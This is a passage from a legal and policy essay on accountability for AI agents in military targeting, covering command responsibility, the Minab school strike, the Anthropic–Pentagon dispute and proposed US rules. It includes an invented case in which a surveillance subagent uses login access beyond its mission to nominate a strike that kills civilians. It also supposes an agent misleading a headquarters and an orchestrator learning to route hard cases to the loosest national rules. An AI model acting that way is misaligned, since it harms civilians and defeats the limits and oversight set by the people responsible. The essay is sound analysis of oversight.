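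The International Criminal Court acquitted the commander in its most important case on article 28. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, had sent his militia into the Central African Republic, where its members murdered, raped and pillaged in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him in 2016, but appeals judges reversed the conviction in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance. A commander must take the reasonable measures open to her at the time, not every measure someone can think of afterwards, a standard that would have helped Yamashita's defence in 1945.

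### Testing the elements against an agent

Effective control is the element of command responsibility that is easiest to apply to AI agents. A commander who can revoke an agent's permissions with one message has more power to prevent harm than a camp commander has over guards on a night shift. But the person with that power may not be the one in charge on the organization chart. If only a network administrator in another headquarters can stop a subagent, the colonel whose mission it serves doesn't control it in any material sense.

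Nobody can punish an agent, but a commander can preserve its logs and report the failure to people who can correct it. The appeal judgment in Bemba suggests how a court might judge the commander's efforts. She could hardly retrain a vendor's model during a battle, but if she left the agent running for three days after a serious warning, she would have trouble arguing that this was reasonable.

What a commander knew is harder to assess when agents produce so many records. Suppose an agent writes 12,000 log entries a day, and one of them records a subagent using a tool outside its authority. Under the Čelebići rule, the colonel in command might be treated as having that information even if she never saw it. That could hold her responsible for missing an entry no human could be expected to find, but disregarding the entry would let a headquarters avoid responsibility by burying warnings in its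 logs. A court applying the "should have known" standard could ask whether a properly run headquarters would have had an alert for such entries.

The doctrine fails on a more basic requirement, that a subordinate has committed a crime. War crimes require a guilty mind, which an agent lacks in law. If an agent misidentifies a family's truck as a rocket launcher and nominates it as a target, it commits no crime that a superior could have prevented or punished. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic raised this objection to autonomous weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Judges could try to extend the doctrine by analogy, but article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime that way, and a defense lawyer would argue that the same limit applies to the doctrine in article 28.

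Command responsibility therefore applies to the people around an agent, and only by analogy to the agent itself. If a duty officer knowingly approves strikes on civilians and blames the agent's list, her commander can be liable for her crime under the ordinary rules. But if she honestly believes what her screen shows, she may have committed no crime, in which case there is none for her commander to be liable for. An agent that convincingly misleads everyone in a headquarters could thus reduce their exposure to criminal liability.

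### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described this problem long before armed forces had language-model agents. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for its defects, and the operator answers for using it badly. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither can predict its behavior. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

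Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and asked who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are theirs. The commander can't control which target it picks, so blaming her would be unfair. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

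One reply is that somebody decided to use the weapon. Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that a person who chooses how and when to employ an autonomous weapon remains accountable for that choice. Hepworth and colleagues make much the same point about the human decisions that lead to deployment. This refutes the claim that nobody did anything, but it doesn't establish that anyone was blameworthy, because ten people in a chain of decisions can each have acted reasonably on what they knew.

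Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted that possibility in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build bridges to withstand a certain flood, and if a far greater one destroys a well-built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller argued that regulators could similarly set a tolerable failure rate for weapons, and that people would be responsible for setting it and keeping to it. The comparison is useful, but people who cross a bridge usually belong to the society that set its safety standard, while the civilians a targeting agent puts at risk have no say in its failure rate.

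Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. This would help victims' families and give governments a reason to buy better systems, but it wouldn't establish which officer should have opened the video.

These replies narrow the gap Matthias described. Agents are unpredictable in a particular run, but testers can estimate how often they fail over many runs, and a person who knows that rate knows something about the risk she is taking. The remaining danger is that several people each contribute a fault too small for a court to act on.

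### Using an agent known to be unreliable

Suppose testers tell a commander that her agent names the wrong target 2 percent of the time, and she plans 200 strikes. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, she should expect four wrong strikes. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent.

It is debatable whether she then knows she will hit civilians. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person knows a consequence if she is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor would point to the campaign, in which an error is almost certain, while the defense would point to the particular strike, which had a 98 percent chance of being right. War crimes law mostly concerns individual attacks, which favors the defense. A human staff might also be wrong 3 percent of the time, so the error rate alone doesn't prove that she shouldn't have used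 the agent.

It is more useful to ask what the commander could have checked. Human Rights Watch notes that customary law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. If the target is unlikely to move, and a second image would take four minutes and cut the expected errors from four to one, skipping it is hard to defend. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify must also cover the accuracy and reliability of any AI system that supports the decision. On that view, a commander who never asked for the error rate has neglected part of her duty.

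Whether the neglect is criminal depends on the court. In the Galić case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about how much room that leaves for recklessness. An American officer is more likely to face her own military's courts. The blog post *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) suggests article 92 of the US military code, which covers dereliction of duty. Prosecutors would have to prove that she had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that she meant to hit civilians.

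### A surveillance order that ends in a strike

An invented case shows how the blame might divide. At 0500 a colonel authorizes an agent only to watch a road outside a town and report any rocket launchers. The agent starts a subagent to examine drone video, and at 0731 the subagent labels a truck as a probable launcher. It sends the label to the division's strike queue, which its login lets it write to. The queue shows the label as a target nomination, in the same format as nominations from human analysts. A duty officer with 25 entries waiting approves it after nine seconds. The truck was carrying irrigation pipes, and the strike kills six people.

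Suppose an inquiry later establishes the following.

| Person | What she or he knew | What she or he could have stopped | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel | The agent could start subagents, but she didn't know that they could write to the strike queue. | She could have demanded a list of every system within the agent's reach. | Her signed order, and the access list if anyone gave her one |
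| Duty officer | Her screen showed a label, a position and "91 percent," but not the limits of the agent's mission. | She could have opened the video, in which the pipes are visible. | A copy of her screen, with a record of what she opened and when |
| Program office manager | One login covered both reading and writing. | He could have issued a read-only login. | The access request and his reasons for approving it |
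| Tester | Subagents sent material outside their task in 4 of 200 test runs. | She could have recommended against fielding, but rated the fault as minor. | The test report and the list of people who received it |
| Developer | A model installed nine days earlier delegated work more often. | He could have warned the units that used it. | Release notes, internal tests and delivery receipts |

The colonel's superiors can hold her accountable even though the agent went beyond her order. She is unlikely to bear criminal command responsibility, because the duty officer was not clearly her subordinate and may have committed no crime. A charge of dereliction would be more plausible if she had received the tester's report, because she would then have known that subagents sometimes left their assigned task. If the tester filed the report in a database that only the program office could open, the inquiry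 should ask the program manager why it went no further.

The duty officer is closest to direct liability, and her nine-second review looks damning. But whoever wrote the strike cell's standing orders may deserve more of the blame if those orders call for 300 decisions an hour. That pace leaves her 12 seconds for each decision, and opening the video takes 30, so proper verification is impossible. Her record at other times also matters. If she opened the video for most nominations on a quiet night, she knew how to check and probably ran out of time.

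The developer has strong legal protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued makers of the Aegis system and lost in 1992, because the law bars claims arising from combat. A Lawfare commentary argues that private companies shouldn't be expected to guard against inappropriate military use of AI. That is reasonable when an army misuses a product, but only the developer could have told these units that the new model delegated more.

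The colonel's signed limits would have prevented the deaths if the strike queue had checked strikes against them. Someone would have had to decide to build that check, and judging by the table, the program manager was probably best placed to ask for it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The most widely discussed real case is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the school, which stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to *UN mission*, The Times of Israel's report on the findings of UN investigators, the school had operated since 2016, a wall separated it from the compound, and it had murals for children on the outside.

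Reported death tolls differ. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported that Iran's ambassador in Geneva said in the first days that 150 students had died. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times a total of at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch, which matched some of the reported names with details on body bags and caskets. Lyngaas reports that Iranian state media said at least 168 children had died. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted these figures because they all came from the regime, and noted that the US government had confirmed none.

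Later counts are lower. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 students, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Because the two counts are close, the best current estimate is roughly 155 to 160, although the UN team also relied partly on Iranian information. Higher figures were still circulating in June, when ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave a toll of more than 165.

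The Pentagon opened a command investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of that command, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. Some legal commentators write that the United States has acknowledged responsibility, but in September the government had still not publicly accepted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

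That article is the fullest account of the inquiry, and it relies on unnamed officials. They described a series of missed chances rather than one disastrous decision. The military had classified the site years earlier as part of the naval compound, and nobody corrected the entry in the main targeting database. One analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Planners were rushing to finish a list of more than 1,000 targets for the first day.

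Cuts had also shrunk Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. The officials said such reviews had been routine in recent years but not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

### What is known about AI's part in Minab

According to the officials, the error began before Maven was involved. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts and now took minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

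Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was negligent before.

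The published accounts do not establish which program ranked the school, how it did so, or what the approving officers saw. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* links Claude to the sorting of targets in the war, but that doesn't show Claude handled this one. Nothing made public so far indicates that an AI agent exceeded its authority. The known facts fit an old database error that both people and software missed on a rushed schedule.

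### The legal dispute over Minab

On 17 September the UN fact-finding mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said that failing to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence," and that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. The mission isn't a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

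The UN inquiry reasoned in part that the repeated hits show the school was "the intended point of impact," according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The hits are good evidence that the missiles went where planners had sent them, but they aren't evidence that the planners knew the building was a school. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* makes the general point that most war crimes of this kind depend on the decision to attack, and that results can help prove what the attacker decided but rarely settle it.

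Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that a violation of the law of war isn't always a war crime, so the United States may have broken its duty to verify even if nobody is criminally guilty. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the attack may be criminal if recklessness led to it. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system used with it.

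The mission attributes awareness of the risk to the United States, but a criminal court would have to attribute it to a person. The analyst who noticed the changes didn't order the strike, and the commander who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note. The American military as a whole had the information it needed, but perhaps no single officer did. Under the Čelebići approach, much would depend on whether the note was available to anyone in the chain of command. The state's responsibility doesn't depend on identifying a person who was aware of the risk.

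The Pentagon still holds the evidence that could settle this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials say the report has been nearly finished for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections. The House committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could still decide when it is complete. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes were still not public.

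Some members of Congress have turned to political remedies. Canal 12's *Buscan juicio político contra secretario de defensa de Estados Unidos* reports that Representative Thomas Massie filed eight impeachment charges against Hegseth, including one accusing him of ignoring laws meant to limit civilian deaths. DeCamp reports that the resolution ties this charge to the school.

### What records have to show

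An inquiry has to establish what authority an agent had at a given moment. In the irrigation truck case, it would need the colonel's signed order, every grant the agent passed to its subagent, and a list of the systems the agent and subagent could each change. The list matters because the order alone would show a harmless surveillance mission. The inquiry could then tell whether the colonel authorized too much, the program office connected too much, or the agent used access that nobody had noticed.

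Evidence of what people knew is harder to preserve. An agent's log may show that a patrol report or a dated photograph was in the system, but not whether it reached the officer who approved the strike. The system should therefore save what was on the officer's screen when she decided, with the source and date of each item, and anything the agent had retrieved but did not show her. It should also record what she opened and for how long. These records would take little storage. At one megabyte per approval, the 13,000 targets of the Iran war's first 38 days would need about 13 gigabytes.

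In the Minab case, such a record could show whether an officer saw that the latest review of the site was ten years old and approved the strike anyway, or whether her screen showed what looked like a current military site, with no date. In the second case, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed the screen and maintained the database. Investigators can't reliably tell which happened from an interview months later.

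The record also has to cover the time before the mission, including the versions of the model and its tools, the test results, earlier incidents, and the name of everyone who was warned about them. It should include the proposals the officer refused, because an officer who rejected six bad nominations that morning was probably reading them. It should also include the orders that set the pace of work, which may explain a nine-second review better than anything about the officer does.

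A unit under investigation shouldn't be able to edit or delete its own records. The system could digitally sign each record, so that later changes can be detected, and immediately send a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command. Secrecy may justify keeping the records from the public for a time, but a commander who can't obtain them can't carry out her duty under article 87 to start proceedings, and outsiders without them can't tell whether she tried.

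Better records will tempt some people to avoid information that could make them liable. If a commander becomes liable once a warning reaches her, her staff may learn to keep warnings from her. An armed force could counter this by requiring her to sign for the current test report and list of known faults before her authorization takes effect. The signed record would make it hard for her to deny receiving the report, or for the program office to claim it had sent a report that it had withheld.

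## Who sets the limits and who can change them

A limit is independent only if the party it constrains can't remove it alone. In the irrigation-truck case, the colonel limited her agent to watching a road. Suppose launchers had begun firing on her troops at 0600 and she had wanted to let the agent request strikes. If her signature alone could have lifted the limit, the limit constrained the agent but not her.

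In armed forces, a higher headquarters already issues the rules of engagement, and a subordinate commander can usually tighten them for her own unit but needs approval to loosen them. An enforcement point could treat an AI agent's authority the same way, accepting one signature to narrow it but requiring two to widen it. How much protection the second signature adds depends on who gives it.

### Four possible holders

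The operational commander has the best claim to set an agent's everyday limits because she knows the ground, can redraw an area in a minute, and is responsible for the result. But she is also under the most pressure to loosen a limit, often in the situation it was written for.

The second approval could come from a separate military authority, such as a theater-level office whose staff don't report to the commander running the operation. The office would have the clearances to see what the commander sees, and it could notice when several brigades have the same trouble with one agent. It could restrain a colonel, but it would not be independent of any superior it shares with the commander, and it would have little power over a defense secretary. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in Directive 3000.09, and Hegseth shrank the Pentagon's test office with a single order.

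The developer is outside the chain of command, so no general can order it to drop a restriction. It also makes many of the important design choices, and Davidovic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers' choices affect the result more as a system becomes more autonomous. But the company is unelected, has a business to protect, and can't see the operation that its software's restrictions are blocking. A dissatisfied army can also buy from a competitor, or remove the refusals from a model it holds, as Nichols does.

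Only a legislature can bind the defense secretary and the president. Its rules apply to every vendor and every commander, and voters can see who supported them. But it acts slowly, writes rules in general terms, and relies on the executive to obey them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can't legally enforce its requirements against a disobedient executive and has to use funding, oversight and impeachment instead. Courts can sometimes help, but only if someone has standing to sue, and civilians in a foreign war zone rarely do.

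Who should set and change a limit therefore depends on the limit. A 500-meter protected zone around a clinic would be too local a detail for a statute, while a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would give little protection if a colonel could lift it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The one big public test of the developer's veto has been Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. According to the company's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon had been using Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses." Anthropic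 says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He said the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making," according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. The two positions overlap almost entirely today, but if the law or the government's reading of it changed, the range of "all lawful uses" would change too, while a vendor's ban would stay the same.

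Anthropic's weapons restriction was also narrower than the publicity suggested, because it covered only fully autonomous weapons. An agent that ranks targets for an officer to approve would appear to fall outside it. This reading is consistent with reports that Claude helped to flag targets in the Iran war.

After the talks failed, President Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in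 its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this kind of designation.

Because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
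| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Ruling | Set the designation aside, because enforcing contract terms in good faith is not subversion | Upheld the designation by two to one, because training Claude to decline tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The department violated the company's rights | The department acted over the contract, not over the company's public statements |

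Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct, which is what the words around it describe, and she warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes. The majority found enough evidence for the Pentagon's concern that built-in restrictions and an unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A staff that learns which requests its model refuses only in the middle of a battle does have a problem, but it is less clear that two restrictions the company had openly declared would cause such a surprise.

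The majority reads the statute broadly. National Law Review points out that this reading could cover a supplier who can cut off access for non-payment or push a software update. If the reading stands, the government has a legal ground for excluding almost any developer that keeps some control over its product.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive. In the meantime, the ban still applies to Pentagon work, despite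 the company's win in California.

Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply a Claude without restrictions, so the Pentagon couldn't remove the developer's limit from the model. It stopped using Claude and turned to other suppliers. A developer can therefore decide what its own product does, but its limit constrains the armed forces only if every capable developer insists on the same one.

### Terms that other developers accepted

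OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It bars the Pentagon from using them to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

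That condition may mean the clause forbids little. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon writes the directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. No court has ruled on this reading, but if one agreed with it, the Pentagon could not change that limit alone.

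OpenAI's practical controls may matter more than the contract's wording. The company said it would run the models on cloud servers, keep its own safety filters in place and involve employees with security clearances. These controls would give it some chance of noticing a forbidden use, whereas a company that only hands over a model under a contract might never find out.

Other suppliers seem to have kept fewer limits on use. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems, and no exceptions have become public. The full contracts are unpublished, so any comparison depends on what companies and officials have chosen to release.

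### The presidential memorandum's rules for vendors

NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump signed in June 2026, turned the Pentagon's side of the dispute into general policy. Its central requirement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, is that a vendor must not be able to switch off, weaken or substantially change a system in service unless the government knows and agrees. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. They are also to bring in several competing suppliers quickly, so that they don't depend on any single one.

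Much of this demand is sensible. A brigade shouldn't lose its planning agent because the vendor objects to the war or because someone has broken into the vendor's servers. But the demand is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's arrangement, in which the vendor runs the safety filter and can adjust it. The vendor could also use that filter to degrade the system, so the filter is compatible with the memorandum only if the government has approved it, and perhaps only until the government withdraws its approval.

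The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which implies that somebody can stop it. It prohibits an arrangement in which only the vendor can do so, but does not specify who else must be able to. An agency could comply by giving that ability only to a network administrator in another headquarters, leaving the colonel using the agent unable to stop it.

The approval requirement could also delay urgent fixes. Suppose a developer discovers at midnight that its newest model delegates work more often than the last one, as in the irrigation-truck case. Withdrawing the model would materially modify a fielded system, so the developer would need permission. The memorandum does not appear to specify which official gives that permission or how quickly. An agency could assign a duty officer who must answer within 30 minutes, and agree in advance on fallbacks that need no approval, such as returning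 to the previous version.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the deeper question is who sets the limits on lawful use. He lists the lab, the executive branch through its own reading of "lawful," the courts and Congress, and argues that it should be Congress. His co-contributor Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. But he doubts that the country benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company, and thinks the accountability rules will work only if the people enforcing them respect institutional checks.

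### What Congress has proposed for fiscal 2027

Congress had not enacted a defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 by 1 December 2026. The fiscal 2026 act contained two modest steps that LawAI counts among the act's most notable AI provisions: the standard framework for assessing models and a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes much further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write Directive 3000.09's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish them by signing a new directive. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, fail-safes for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures,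 unintended behavior and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft covers both subjects of the Anthropic dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would bar the military from applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," and from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The weapons rule is looser than Anthropic's, because a commander could satisfy it by judging when to switch on a fully autonomous weapon, for which Anthropic would still have refused to supply the model.

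The draft's firmest limit is the prohibition on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, because that wording leaves the Pentagon almost nothing to interpret. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Elsewhere, the word "appropriate" leaves the department much of the power to set limits. Tsotniashvili, an expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal, calls codifying the directive necessary but insufficient, and wants more specific rules so that oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial." The draft also assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these systems work against adaptive enemies, though the administration's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

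Rules on weapons may not cover agents that only advise. The House markup would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Agent Network fits that description well. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines, so it could also rewrite them. The Senate's proposed limit would be more independent of the Pentagon but may cover less than the House's.

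Several senators have separate bills. Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require accountable individuals for each system. It covers AI that prioritizes or recommends targets only when the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The committee draft largely follows a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also incorporates substantial parts of Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) and shares that bill's main phrase. A text on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) would subject fielded systems to routine testing "across their entire life cycles," which is close to the continuous evaluation that Richard and colleagues want.

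These provisions may not become law soon. The full Senate has not debated its version because a vote to take it up failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. If Congress doesn't pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, both chambers' bills expire, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were still trying to attach limits on chip exports to the final text. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who sponsored the provisions on human judgment, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so those provisions could return next year.

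### Coalitions

An American statute wouldn't bind an ally's agents. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition scenario in which several nations connect their own agents to one orchestrator, each with its own rules of engagement. Nations that lend forces to a coalition normally keep ultimate command of them. Many also post a red card holder to the coalition's headquarters, an officer who can refuse a mission on her country's behalf.

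A red card works when a planner asks for six aircraft from a particular country, but an orchestrator might pair one nation's drone with another's aircraft in seconds, without anyone requesting it. Suppose it proposes a strike with an expected 0.6 civilian deaths. Nation A, which owns the aircraft, allows up to 1.0, but Nation B, whose drone found the target, allows only 0.2.

| Whose limit prevails | Result | Drawback |
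|---|---|---|
| The strictest limit governs every strike | No strike | Each new member can shrink what all the others may do. |
| Each nation's limit governs its own weapons | A's aircraft attacks | B's drone has helped with a strike that B would have refused. |
| Each nation's limit governs its weapons and its data | No strike, unless A finds the target with its own sensors | B has to be able to trace what happened to its data. |

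Having each nation set limits on its own weapons is closest to present practice, but an orchestrating agent could exploit those limits without anyone intending it. If the goal is to hit launchers quickly, requests to the nation with the loosest rules will succeed most often, and the agent may learn to send the difficult cases there. The coalition as a whole would then operate under the loosest limits, even though every nation obeyed its own.

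Treaties raise the same difficulty. Britain has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States hasn't. The convention lets a member fight alongside a non-member, but the member may not expressly request cluster munitions when it alone chooses the munition. If an orchestrator passes a target from a British drone to an American battery and selects a cluster munition, no British officer has requested one. Britain might have complied with the treaty's wording even though it supplied the target.

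Verification is easiest for weapons. Nation B can put its own enforcement point on its own aircraft, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's software. Checking how its data is used is harder, because whoever runs the orchestrator holds the record of which sensor contributed to which strike. B would need a signed copy of each entry that involves its data, and a way to check that no entries are missing.

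Rules of engagement are also secret, even among allies, so B may refuse to load them into a shared system. It could instead run a program that receives each proposed strike and returns only yes or no. But enough answers reveal the rule. If B's agents may strike only up to some line within a 20-kilometer strip, an ally can locate that line to within 20 meters in ten queries by halving the remaining distance each time. B could limit how many queries it answers and watch for patterns like this one, but it would then sometimes refuse legitimate requests.

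Allies also need a say when someone changes the orchestrator. If an American company supplies it, NSPM-11 requires the US government to approve a material modification but gives the other members no vote. The allies could agree that any one nation may tighten a shared limit, but all must sign to loosen one. A new member's national authority would sign before its systems connect. But unanimity is slow. If each of five duty officers independently answers within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, all five do so only 59 percent of the time.
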